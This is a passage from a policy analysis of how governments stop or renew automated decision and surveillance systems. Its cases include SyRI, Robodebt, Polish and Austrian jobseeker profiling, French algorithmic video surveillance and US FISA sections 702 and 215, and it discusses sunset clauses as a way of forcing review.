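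The court stopped a tool that its users had already largely abandoned, so SyRI is weaker evidence that courts can reverse a system on which administration depends. The judgment did rule out new requests, and it led the steering group to end a project called Dynamisering SyRI, as the group's minutes record (Rijksoverheid, 2022).

The state secretary wanted to develop a new instrument with better safeguards and insisted that the steering group's joint investigations continue, which they did. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch programme Argos obtained documents about such projects in dozens of low-income neighbourhoods, including Overvecht in Utrecht. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* describes lists of risk indicators and the use of data on electricity and water consumption, vehicles, bank accounts and family relationships. The benefits authority had also used a risk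 model to pick out suspicious addresses. The journalists later confirmed that the same model had helped to wrongly accuse thousands of parents in the childcare benefits scandal, over which the Dutch government resigned in January 2021.

Lighthouse Reports concluded that the government had kept using a slightly adapted SyRI. Some of the legal experts who agreed were not neutral, because they belonged to the coalition that had brought the lawsuit. But the overlap in data, neighbourhoods and participating agencies is hard to dismiss. The judgment helps to explain this overlap because it left section 64 in force, so the agencies could still share data as long as they did not use the instrument in section 65.

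After the investigation, the social affairs minister ordered an external review. According to the findings in the papers of the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal), the research firm Pro Facto and its partners concluded that the agencies paid too little explicit attention to whether a joint project justified the intrusion on privacy. The agencies also knew too little about how their own partners selected data. Staff were well aware of the risk of discrimination, but nobody had written working instructions to address it. The court had raised similar concerns about SyRI.

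The steering group kept its neighbourhood projects. According to a ministerial letter on berthub.eu, the consultancy Motivaction recommended reconsidering the group's name because it had unwelcome associations for the public. The ministry was completing a general privacy assessment of the neighbourhood approach at the time.

Section 65 stayed on the statute book for years after the software was stopped. It was still there when the government told the Tweede Kamer (2025) that it wanted to repeal the section formally, with effect back to the date of the judgment. An expiry date would have removed the section without a new bill. In May 2026 the minister responsible, Aartsen (2026), had to correct the bill in *Nota van wijziging* because its parts had been renumbered and the clause on SyRI's end date pointed to the wrong ones. The lower house passed the bill on 29 September 2026, more than six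 and a half years after the judgment, and it then went to the upper house.

The repeal of the legal permission for SyRI is a minor part of that bill. Enneking (2026) explains in *Kamer stemt in met Wet proactieve dienstverlening* that the bill's main purpose is to let municipalities use personal data, including data from the tax administration, to find people who may be missing out on benefits. The Inlichtingenbureau, which combined the files for SyRI, is one of the data agencies that will develop the new services. People can opt out, and the government expects many of them to gain money they are entitled to. The bill puts data similar to SyRI's to a much better use for the people concerned, but it also strengthens the links between agencies.

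### The Dutch law on data-sharing partnerships

The Dutch parliament was also working on a wider law for organisations that pool data, the *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (WGS), which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI". The upper house passed it on 18 June 2024, after asking the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, for another opinion, according to Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (Wgs) deel 1*. The law took effect on 1 March 2025 and covers four existing partnerships. Government.nl's *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) describes their work as fighting organised crime, money laundering and criminal assets.

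The WGS is another law that came after the practice it regulates. It does not directly replace SyRI, because the four partnerships it covers do not include the one that investigates benefit fraud. Agencies can also still share data under other laws, so the WGS neither legalises nor stops the neighbourhood projects.

The act's drafters seem to have learned from the judgment. The *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (Staatsblad, 2024) bans algorithms whose results nobody can trace and check. A person must review how an automated analysis produced its result before a partnership passes the result on, and the partnership must explain to the public which patterns and indicators it uses. It must also arrange regular privacy audits and send the findings to the data protection authority. The SyRI law had none of these duties to explain.

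In other respects the WGS offers less protection than SyRI did. Partnerships may keep personal data for up to five years, whereas SyRI could hold it for only two. A committee checks whether new processing is lawful, but the participants appoint it, so it may not meet the court's concern about independent review. The government can decide by decree which forms of automated analysis to allow. A member of the Tweede Kamer called this perhaps the biggest obstacle to supporting the bill, although the minister regarded such analysis as quite different from SyRI.

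Opposition also continued outside parliament. Computable reports that the FNV and the national council representing benefit recipients feared the act would lead to another scandal like the one over childcare benefits, and that the data protection authority had opposed several drafts. The SyRI ruling did not prevent the next law, but it did lead to the law being drafted more carefully. Distrust remained despite the ruling and the new safeguards.

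### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia's benefits agency, Centrelink, calculated benefits from what a person earned each fortnight, while the tax office had employers' figures for the whole year. Governments had compared the two sets of figures for decades, with officials investigating the discrepancies. Robodebt, which the government launched nationally in 2016, left most of that investigation to software and to the people who received its letters.

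If someone's tax records showed more income than they had reported to Centrelink, the agency asked them to explain the difference, sometimes years later. If they did not reply or could no longer find their payslips, the software divided their annual income evenly across the fortnights of the year, treated the result as what they had earned in each one, and calculated how much benefit they had to pay back.

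Suppose a benefit of A$600 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses their job. They claim the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly report no income.

| | Actual income per fortnight on benefit | Averaged income per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| Income counted | A$0 | A$1,000 |
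| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
| Debt for 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The annual income of A$26,000 is correct, and so is the division by 26. The mistake is to assume that the person earned A$1,000 in fortnights when they earned nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same wage all year, but it fails for students with summer jobs, casual workers and people who move in and out of work, who are the people most likely to claim benefits for part of a year.

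Averaging can also hide an overpayment. If someone on benefit earns A$200 in 13 of the year's 26 fortnights and nothing in the rest, their average is A$100 a fortnight and the software calculates no reduction in benefit. They should have received A$50 less in each fortnight they worked. The method could therefore overstate or understate what people owed, but the government used it only to claim money back.

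### A permission that did not cover the method

Australia already had a law on automated decisions when Robodebt began. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 let the head of the department use computer programs for any decision the department could make, and treated the result as the head's own. This permission was even broader than Finland's, because it did not exclude cases that need judgment or require officials to write down the rules in advance.

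Permission to use a computer does not change the evidence a decision requires. Claiming back a benefit required evidence of what the person had actually earned in the relevant fortnights, whether an official or software made the decision. An annual average was not enough, so the debts would have been just as unlawful if officials had calculated them by hand.

The general statute allowing Centrelink to automate decisions removed one possible objection to Robodebt, but not the decisive one. Someone correctly told that the law allowed this automation could easily have concluded that their debt was lawful.

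The department had received legal warnings before the launch. Tribunals also ruled against it, but this had little effect on the scheme. Terry Carney, a legal scholar who sat on the federal appeals tribunal, ruled in 2017 that averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, so the ruling was not published and did not bind anyone in other cases. In his chapter in *Automated States*, part of a book edited by Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), Carney argues that the government "gamed" this form of review. He had a personal stake in the dispute, but his figures support the claim, since outside review corrected only 0.05 per cent of robodebts.

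### What it took to stop Robodebt

Deanna Amato challenged her Robodebt debt in the Federal Court, and the government conceded in November 2019 that it had no adequate basis for claiming the money. It had announced days earlier that it would no longer rely on averaging alone. Robodebt had reached hundreds of thousands of people in the roughly three years since its national launch.

In May 2020 the government said it would refund all debts that it had based wholly or partly on averaged income. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 people. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in a class action, and agreed to a further A$475 million in September 2025. These sums total more than A$1.3 billion.

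That figure mixes different kinds of cost. The A$751 million was never the government's money, so returning it was not really a cost of stopping. The A$587 million in compensation was a cost of running the scheme for so long. Carney calls Robodebt a A$1.8 billion catastrophe, but that is roughly the total debt the government claimed, including debts it never collected. None of these figures measures the cost of switching the software off early, which would probably have been very low.

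The government also did not have to find staff to replace the scheme. At its peak in late 2016, the scheme started about 20,000 reviews a week, roughly as many as officials had previously handled in a year. Instead of trying to do these reviews by hand, the agency raised fewer debts, which a benefits office can do far more easily than it can pay fewer pensions.

Carney thinks earlier automation was useful on the whole, and that it prevented some of the worst errors while the agency cut staff drastically and lost skilled and experienced people. But his account also suggests that this automation reduced the agency's ability to work by hand, so returning to purely manual work would have been difficult long before Robodebt began.

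The data link between the tax office and Centrelink became closer. From December 2020, wages counted under the law when an employer paid them rather than when a person earned them. Centrelink also began filling in people's income reports with the wage figures that employers sent to the tax office each payday. This is much better than averaging because it uses current amounts that people can check. The rule change also shows how an administration can respond to a failure by changing the benefit rules to suit the data it can get.

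The royal commission on Robodebt, held after the scheme had ended, established who had known about the legal problem and when. Its report of July 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with plain-language explanations, a clear way to challenge a decision, and access to the algorithms for independent experts. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems.

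The government accepted these recommendations or agreed with them in principle in November 2023. A year later, the Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper on the framework and took comments until January 2025. Meanwhile, the government left section 6A in place. Agreeing on general rules to prevent another unlawful method has taken far longer than the court case that ended this one.

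### Australia legalises an older calculation method

Australian officials had a second problem with calculating people's income, which predated Robodebt and is easy to confuse with it. Before December 2020, a person's payslip often covered parts of two Centrelink fortnights. Staff and their calculation software then spread the pay evenly over the days the payslip covered, a method called income apportionment.

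For example, a payslip shows A$700 for 14 days, of which seven belong to one fortnight and seven to the next. Apportionment counts A$350 in each. But if the person did all the work in the first week, they earned the whole A$700 in the first fortnight. The error is usually smaller than in Robodebt, because the method uses real payslips and moves the money by days instead of months. The method could still produce the wrong benefit, though, and the law at the time did not allow it as the agency had used it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the practice in two reports in 2023.

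In 2025, parliament dealt with this through the Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act. The act made the past use of apportionment valid instead of ordering the agency to recalculate the old debts. It also set up a scheme under which affected people could apply for up to A$600.

This goes further than the Finnish law, which did not validate past decisions, and resembles the British act on automated tax penalties. The practical argument for it is strong. The agency had used apportionment on millions of debts over many years, and many people would no longer have had the payslips or rosters needed for a correct calculation. Some would have owed more under the correct rules.

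The argument against validating the decisions is that people who had paid too much because of an unlawful calculation lost their best legal claim, and A$600 may be less than they lost. Ministers could also learn that larger mistakes are safer for them, since the number of affected decisions was a reason to validate them. Robodebt is a counterexample, because the government refunded hundreds of thousands of debts. The two cases probably ended differently because of the size of the individual errors, the public outrage over Robodebt, and the fact that refunding everyone was simpler than recalculating each debt.

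### Profiling unemployed people in Poland and Austria

Poland authorised the profiling of unemployed people by statute in 2014, before the practice began. Job centres asked them 24 questions on subjects such as age, skills, health and willingness to work. A program scored the answers and put each person in one of three groups, which determined what help they could get. People in the third group, scored as furthest from employment, had the fewest options. Staff could overrule the result but hardly ever did.

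The Polish human rights commissioner challenged the profiling law before the Constitutional Tribunal. In June 2018 the tribunal ruled that the statute itself, not a ministerial regulation, had to specify which personal data job centres could collect for profiling. Parliament could have fixed this by moving the list into the statute, but it abolished profiling in 2019. The state audit office had also criticised the system, and many job centres did not find it useful.

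Poland is therefore a better example than the Netherlands of a political choice to reverse a system. Parliament used the opportunity created by the tribunal to consider whether it wanted profiling at all. Stopping the system was easy because advisers had still been meeting unemployed people and arranging their training, so they could go back to choosing each person's help themselves.

Austria stopped its system before it was in general use. The public employment service, the AMS, had commissioned a statistical model that estimated people's chances of finding work from characteristics including age, gender, education and previous employment. The AMS planned to spend less on expensive training for those with the lowest chances. In August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using the model from January 2021, because it found no sufficient legal basis for it.

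The legal dispute lasted longer than the system's trial. A federal court overturned the prohibition in December 2020. Three years later, the supreme administrative court set that judgment aside and sent the case back, following the EU court's ruling on credit scores. If advisers relied on the score in practice, the AMS might need specific authorisation under Article 22. The AMS had argued that its advisers would make the decisions, and Polish law had similarly provided that job centre staff would make them.

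### Comparing the four layers

The software was the easiest layer to reverse in all four cases, and the data links were the hardest.

| System | Legal permission | Software | Data links | Staff who could do the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI, Netherlands | Without effect since 2020, repeal still under way in 2026 | Stopped | Largely kept under other provisions | Investigators remained |
| Robodebt, Australia | General permission kept | Debt calculation by averaging stopped | Kept and made closer | Too few for the same number of reviews |
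| Profiling, Poland | Abolished in 2019 | Stopped | Job centres kept their ordinary records | Advisers remained |
| Employment model, Austria | Disputed in the courts | Never in general use | The AMS kept its ordinary records | Advisers remained |

Data links last because they serve many purposes. An office that stops using exchanged data to find fraud may still need the exchange to calculate a benefit or save people from filling in forms. A judge who finds one use unlawful has no reason to forbid the others. Anyone who wants to end a link has to object to each purpose separately, because one good purpose is enough to keep it.

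The Dutch and Australian cases loosely fit Peterson's prediction of partial rollback, but they don't test his mechanism of rising repair costs. The Dutch agencies kept sharing data because it was lawful and they wanted to. There is no sign that they tried to stop and found it too expensive.

The staff column looks reassuring mainly because administration could continue immediately without any of these programs. SyRI suggested investigations, Robodebt pursued old debts, and the Polish and Austrian programs sorted people whom an adviser would see anyway. The Finnish tax system is different because someone has to assess the tax.

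A case from Idaho is closer to that situation. From 2011 the state used software to set individual care budgets for disabled people in its Medicaid health programme. Some people's budgets shrank although their needs had grown, and nobody could explain why. A federal court found that the software's use violated participants' constitutional right to due process. But every participant still needed a budget, so the state could not drop the method without replacing it, and people depended on the old amounts while it did so.

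### Who forced the stop

Courts played a part in all four cases. The Dutch judges ruled on the law, the Australian government gave up before the court could decide the main question, and the Polish tribunal left the choice to parliament. In Austria, the data protection authority acted before the courts did. It was the only institution in the four cases to step in before a system was in general use, when there were few past decisions to correct.

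An authority that acts early can therefore save a great deal of money, but it has less evidence to work with. This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma. The Austrian authority had to judge how advisers would use a score that most of them had never seen, whereas the Australian court was ruling on an actual debt and knew how the software had calculated it.

Courts are also limited by what the claimants ask for. The SyRI claimants challenged the whole scheme and won on its central provision, but the wider data exchange survived because the court thought it lawful. Parliament could have reviewed the whole scheme at once, but it mostly acted later, when all that remained was to remove old text or write rules for other partnerships.

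The cost of stopping these systems seems to have depended mostly on how many decisions the government had to correct and how much money it had taken from people. The table does not show that a statute makes a system harder to stop. SyRI and the Polish program had specific statutes and were stopped fairly cheaply, while Robodebt, which had only a general permission, was by far the most expensive to undo.

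### Withdrawals that nobody notices

These cases became well known because someone went to court or because many people were harmed. Governments also drop systems with little publicity. Australia's disability insurance agency tested a chatbot, Nadia, to take over some of its contact with clients. It ended the project at the pilot stage because, as Carney reports, a single wrong answer could disrupt a person's life. In July 2021 the agency also shelved a plan to score applicants and assign them one of 400 standard support budgets.

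If early withdrawals are common, the famous cases make stopping a system look slower and more expensive than it usually is. An office that ends a pilot after six months has nothing to refund and needs no royal commission. SyRI might also have ended quietly if the claimants had not sued, because agencies had stopped asking for it.

A study of stopped systems also has a bias in the opposite direction, because it leaves out every system that governments wanted to stop and couldn't. It would omit, for example, the statistical tool that Australia has used for decades to classify jobseekers. According to Carney, the tool survived for nearly twenty years after critics first pointed out its risks, with few basic changes. He agrees with another researcher, Davidson, that path dependence and low cost were two of the main reasons, and adds that the government had little interest in designing an alternative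 with the people affected.

It is hard to know which bias is larger without a record of all systems, including those that offices drop early. Finland's published deployment decisions could eventually provide part of that record, if a researcher saved them every year and asked what replaced each system that disappeared.

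## Laws that expire unless renewed

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so it would have removed SyRI's legal basis without a repeal bill. If one chamber of a parliament wants to keep an automated system and the other wants to stop it, a permanent law lets the system continue because the chambers cannot agree to repeal it, while a law with a sunset clause expires because they cannot agree to renew it.

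A review date, which several AI laws have, is weaker than a sunset clause because the law continues if legislators do nothing after the review. A sunset clause also takes effect without anybody going to court, as people did over SyRI and Robodebt. But the clause achieves little if legislators renew the law without much thought. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from surveillance law, where France and the United States have repeatedly attached expiry dates to controversial powers.

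### Arguments for temporary and experimental laws

Jacob Gersen, an American legal scholar, set out the case for sunset clauses in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A legislature that faces a new risk often has to act before it knows much. A temporary law lets it decide again after seeing the law at work, and correct an overreaction to a recent shock. Gersen also expected temporary laws to shift power from the executive to the legislature, because an agency that wants to keep its powers has to come back and justify them. The drawback is that the legislature has to pass the law again to keep it in force.

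A made-up example shows when an expiry date is worth the extra evaluation and legislation. A new system has a 60 per cent chance of a net benefit of 10 a year and a 40 per cent chance of a net harm of 12 a year. Over ten years, a permanent law has an expected value of 12, which is 60 per cent of 100 minus 40 per cent of 120. If parliament can tell after two years whether the system works, and stops it if it doesn't, the possible harm falls from 120 to 24 and the expected value rises to about 50. This gain of 38 depends entirely on parliament's willingness to stop a system that doesn't work. If it would act on a bad evaluation only one time in four, the gain falls to less than 10, and the cost of evaluating and legislating again could easily exceed that.

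Sofia Ranchordás, who has compared temporary laws in several countries, distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). A sunset clause only sets an end date, while an experimental law lets the legislature try out a rule for a limited time, often in only some places, and evaluate it before deciding whether to make it general. Ranchordás thinks both can help law keep up with new technology. She also discusses the objections that experiments treat people unequally and make the law less predictable. An experiment without clear aims or a sound method has these disadvantages, and legislators learn very little from it.

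The main objection to sunset clauses is that renewal becomes routine. By the time a law is due to expire, the agency using the powers it grants has trained staff, signed contracts and come to rely on those powers for other work. The agency also holds most of the evidence about how useful they are. Legislators who let the law lapse may be blamed if something goes wrong, and few people will give them credit for any harm they prevent.

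An expiry date may help a technology become entrenched, because legislators who would reject a permanent permission might accept a short trial. In Arthur's model, a short period of support can put a technology permanently ahead.

### France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance

In May 2023, the French parliament authorised an experiment for the Paris Olympics in which software analysed live images from security cameras and drones. The software looked for eight situations listed in a government decree: abandoned objects, weapons, movement in the wrong direction, people or vehicles in closed areas, falls, crowd movements, overcrowding and fires. It alerted security staff, who decided what to do. The law banned facial recognition and allowed the software only at sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. The permission ended on 31 March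 2025.

The software does not make automated decisions in the sense used here. Supporters emphasise this in an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, and add that it does not identify anyone. The software is closer to SyRI, which officials also used to decide where to look.

France's Constitutional Council examined the law before it took effect. It upheld the experiment on condition that the prefect, the state's local representative, end a permit as soon as the reasons for it no longer applied.

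An evaluation committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a retired senior administrative judge, studied how the Paris police, the transport operators and others had used the software. Its report, which Vie publique hosts, describes the calibration phase as crucial and notes that operators went about it in different ways. The results differed a good deal by task:

- The software was fairly good at noticing people in closed areas and movement in the wrong direction, where staff can mark the area or the permitted direction on the image beforehand.
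- Its results for overcrowding varied with the position of the camera. It had trouble counting people when there were very many of them, which is when the count matters most.
- Crowd movements were difficult to define in advance. Falls, fires and weapons produced little usable evidence.
- Abandoned objects went badly. At the national railway, SNCF, the software raised 270 alerts, of which 62 per cent were false and only 21 (about one in thirteen) were useful.

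K/Bidi and Faucillon (2026), two members of parliament who opposed the experiment, write in *Amendement N°CL513* that the software mistook street furniture and homeless people for forgotten luggage.

The committee judged how well the software detected things, which is easier than judging whether it made events safer. The police could have tested the effect on safety by using the software at a random selection of similar matches and comparing how quickly staff noticed intrusions with and without it. The French experiment included no such comparison, so parliament could learn from it which functions were unreliable but not how much the reliable ones helped.

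### How the end date moved from 2025 to 2030

In October 2024, before the committee reported, the government signalled that it wanted to use the software more widely. Parliament then added an extension to a transport security bill. An amendment at first reading must be linked at least indirectly to the bill, and the Constitutional Council ruled on 24 April 2025 that this one was not, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) recalls in a submission on another law. The original permission had already expired by the time of the ruling, which was about procedure and did not question the surveillance itself.

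| Date | What happened | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Parliament authorises the experiment | 31 March 2025 |
| April 2025 | The Constitutional Council strikes down an extension | Already expired |
| March 2026 | The law on the 2030 Winter Olympics revives the experiment | 31 December 2027 |
| June 2026 | A committee of the lower house rejects a further extension | 31 December 2027 |
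| August 2026 | The Constitutional Council upholds most of a public order law that contains the extension | 31 December 2030 |

Because of the sunset clause, the police and transport operators had no permission to use the software for almost a year. Authorities could not rely on older laws during the gap. In one case, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, had found that existing law did not permit an algorithm for detecting intrusions at school entrances. In January 2026, the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, rejected procedural objections to that finding.

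Some use continued after expiry, however. In the debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), an opponent of the revival said some cities already had such software even though the law allowed it only for events like the Olympics.

Parliament revived the experiment on 20 March 2026, with an end date of 31 December 2027. In an earlier committee debate at the Assemblée nationale, one speaker argued that the experiment had been too short, especially for the algorithms, and should continue. The speaker also supported an end date well before the 2030 Games, on the grounds that an experiment should not go on for ever.

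Less than five months later, the government's next public order bill, known as RIPOST, moved that date to the end of 2030. On 18 June, members of the law committee voted to delete the extension. Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026) argued in *Amendement N°CL318* that evaluation had shown the tools to be ineffective. The government tabled an amendment in the Assemblée nationale to restore the extension. The Socialist members Fégné, Garot and colleagues tried to keep 2027 as the end date, arguing that the results were already known, but the extension was restored in full.

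The new law also covers more places. According to the joint committee's text in the Assemblée nationale's *Réponses immédiates aux phénomènes troublant l'ordre public, la sécurité et la tranquillité* (2026), the software may now monitor buildings and public places that are particularly exposed, permanently or in exceptional circumstances, to terrorism or serious violence. The interior minister sets the list of places. A permit for an event lasts a month and can be renewed. A permit for a permanently exposed building lasts as long as the camera permit, normally five years, so a single permit could cover the rest of the experiment.

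The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August 2026 (RTL, *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"*, 2026), and the extension is in force as article 50. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) calls the whole sequence a strategy of small steps and notes that the authorities had already found sufficient risk at Taylor Swift concerts. The group also asks whether the evaluation committee will continue, which matters because the committee's report gave opponents their best evidence.

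The small-steps criticism fits the dates well. A 22-month experiment is now due to end more than seven and a half years after it began, and its scope has grown from events to permanent sites. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026) shows that senators filed a bill on 12 May 2026 to make the technology generally available. But parliament's joint committee rejected an amendment that would have legalised similar software in supermarkets. Shops already use it widely despite rulings against it.

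It is hard to say whether the temporary law caused this growth. The government might have asked for the same powers in 2026 even if parliament had refused the experiment in 2023, particularly with another Olympics coming. The experiment gave supporters a text to amend, and moving an expiry date from 2027 to 2030 is easier than defending a new kind of surveillance. But a permanent law in 2023 would have given opponents no expiry date, no year without legal permission for the surveillance, and fewer votes on the subject.

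### Section 702 and its 2026 deadline

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) explains that American communications companies have to help. The collection also routinely includes Americans' messages, as McKinney points out in *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (2026) for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns against the programme.

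Like the Finnish law, section 702 came after the practice it authorised. President George W. Bush had approved warrantless collection in 2001, and newspapers revealed it in 2005. Congress passed a temporary law in 2007 and section 702 in 2008, when it also protected phone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help. It renewed section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal was contested, and an amendment that would have required warrants to search for Americans' messages failed in the House of Representatives on a tie, 212 to 212. The renewal also widened the range of companies that have to help.

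The permission was due to expire in April 2026. The House voted down a five-year renewal and an 18-month one that President Trump wanted, so Congress extended the law to 30 April, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). On 29 April, the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191. It included tougher penalties for abuse and required the FBI to give written statements for searches involving Americans, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The Senate declined to take it up, The Washington Times (2026) reports. Both chambers settled for another 45 days, which CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) called "a regular ritual for the Hill". The House approved that extension by 261 to 111.

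Section 702 expired on 12 June. Members of both parties had helped defeat another temporary extension, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). States Newsroom's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (2026) reports that this was the first missed deadline in nearly two decades. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames Trump's attempt to link the renewal to a voting bill that could not pass.

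This is strong evidence that renewal is not automatic, even for a power that agencies rely on heavily, but much weaker evidence that legislators reviewed the power carefully. A deadline gives leverage to anyone with a demand, even one unrelated to the law. The two chambers also disagreed over how long to renew the power and on what terms, so some members who helped it expire may well have wanted to keep it.

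The expiry did not stop the collection either, because a federal court approves the programme for a year at a time and the law lets collection continue until that approval runs out. McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that companies still had to hand over communications, although some legislators worried that they would refuse and go to court. In 2008, when the temporary law of 2007 lapsed for about five months, agencies also carried on under existing approvals.

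### The call-records programme under section 215

In 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) also began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The records show which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what people said. In 2006, the government persuaded the surveillance court that section 215 of the Patriot Act allowed this collection. The section let the FBI demand business records relevant to an investigation, and the government argued in secret that almost all call records could be relevant.

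Congress renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011, before the public knew about the programme. The government had made classified information about it available to members, but many did not read it, and some newly elected members were never told it was available. Congress could not meaningfully review this use of the law at either deadline, because most voters and many legislators did not know about it.

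Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 changed that. In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. The section was due to expire a few weeks later, and Congress replaced bulk collection with a narrower system. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a judge's approval to request those linked to a particular suspect.

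The narrower system also performed badly. In 2018, the NSA deleted hundreds of millions of records because companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive. It stopped using the system in early 2019. The oversight board reported a year later that the system had cost about $100 million and led to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which contained information the FBI did not already have.

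Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020, before the two chambers agreed on a bill to renew most of it and end the call-records programme. The Senate passed an amended version in May, but Trump then threatened a veto and House leaders withdrew the bill. Expiry removed some powers that the FBI still wanted, along with one that the NSA had already abandoned. As with section 702, an exception let the FBI keep using the powers in investigations that had already begun.

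### What differed between the two American powers

Both permissions eventually expired amid a political dispute, so their expiry is weak evidence of their value. Agencies still wanted to use one more than the other.

| | Section 702 | Call records under section 215 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of usefulness | The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily briefing relies on it | Two reports with new information in about four years |
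| Cost | No comparable public figure | About $100 million from 2015 to 2019 |
| Who depended on it | Several intelligence agencies | Few people by 2019, when the NSA stopped using it |
| Substitutes | Individual court orders, which are slower and harder to get | Ordinary requests for particular records |
| Effect of expiry | Collection continued under the court's approval | The programme had already stopped |

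Usefulness probably mattered most, but the two figures for it are not comparable. The government's 60 per cent measures how often the briefing draws on section 702, and may include passages for which other sources would have been enough. The figure for call records comes from an independent board, which counted what the programme added. Had the board counted every report that used call records, the figure would have been 15 out of 15.

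A power looks more useful when there is no good substitute for it. Investigators could still get the call records of a known suspect, so they lost little when the bulk programme ended. Section 702, by contrast, covers hundreds of thousands of foreign targets a year, and agencies could not prepare an individual court application for each. The agency that would need to develop a substitute has little reason to do so while Congress keeps renewing the law.

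Cost probably mattered less, because $100 million over several years is very little for American intelligence agencies. The cost became a convincing argument only after the board had shown how little the money bought.

### What makes a renewal vote a real review

An independent evaluation before the vote helped in France and in the American call-records case. It gave opponents facts from outside their own campaign and gave other legislators a reason to reconsider. But the evaluator has to remain independent. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the oversight board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum before the section 702 deadline.

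France's experiment also shows that an evaluation settles little if parliament has not said in advance what would count as failure. Opponents concluded from the weak results that the experiment should end, while supporters concluded that it needed more time. Both conclusions were reasonable because the 2023 law didn't specify how many false alarms were too many. Under such a law, supporters can keep citing bad results as a reason for another extension.

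Parliament could have set a limit for each function. For example, the law might have barred the software from looking for abandoned objects if more than half of the alerts were false. Given its results, SNCF would have had to stop using that function but could have kept the more reliable detection of intrusions. A fair limit is hard to choose before anyone has used the system. A high rate of false alarms may be acceptable for weapons, where one correct alert could save lives, but not for luggage. Agencies might also record doubtful alerts as correct once their permission depends on the rate of false alarms. None of the three powers had published criteria of this kind, so the argument for them rests on what went wrong in France, without an example of them working.

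A working alternative to an automated system makes it possible to act on a bad evaluation. In 2015, Congress could replace bulk collection with targeted requests rather than leave investigators with nothing. French security staff could go back to watching the screens themselves, which made the year without permission manageable. The alternative has to be kept working, so an agency may need to have some staff do the task by hand throughout a trial.

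The practical effect of expiry depends on the transitional rules. A long transition, such as letting a year-long court approval run its full term after the law expires, protects work in progress but also removes much of the pressure to decide whether to renew the law. Without any transition, a political dispute could interrupt a service overnight.

### Why benefits and taxes are different

These are surveillance laws, so they are only a limited guide to benefit and tax decisions. The police can manage without a camera's alerts, but a tax office that loses permission to automate still has to assess everyone, which by the Finnish estimate would take about 2,000 more staff. Parliament would almost certainly renew such a permission regardless of an evaluation's results, and the authorities would know this in advance.

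Tax and benefit systems should also be easier to review than surveillance by intelligence agencies, which can keep the evidence secret. A benefits office can publish how many automated decisions it had to correct and compare them with decisions that officials made. People also receive these decisions and can complain about them, which hardly anyone can do about a search of their messages.

A sunset clause might work better if it applied to one kind of decision at a time. The Finnish State Treasury made at most 42,500 decisions a year in two groups of insurance cases. About six people could make these decisions by hand at the pace implied by the Tax Administration's staffing estimate, or about 60 at a tenth of that pace. Parliament could therefore let the permission to automate these decisions expire if the results were poor, while the tax office continued to calculate ordinary assessments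 by computer.

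## Experiments and surveys on whether legality ends doubt

A sunset clause is of little use unless somebody still wants to stop the system when the deadline comes. If people accept an automated system as soon as it is lawful, few will press parliament to reconsider it. A statute removes the ombudsman's objection that there is no legal basis, but it may or may not remove the public's doubts. Psychologists have studied how people respond to new laws in general, and other researchers have asked people what they think of computers making official decisions.

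### Laws that seem certain and laws that might still fail

Psychologists have two opposing theories of how people respond when a government restricts their freedom. One is that people rationalise, persuading themselves that something they are stuck with is not so bad. The other is that they show reactance, resenting the restriction and valuing the lost freedom more. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalise a restriction that seems certain and react against one that might still be avoided.

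In the first experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. Some of the others read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. The students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

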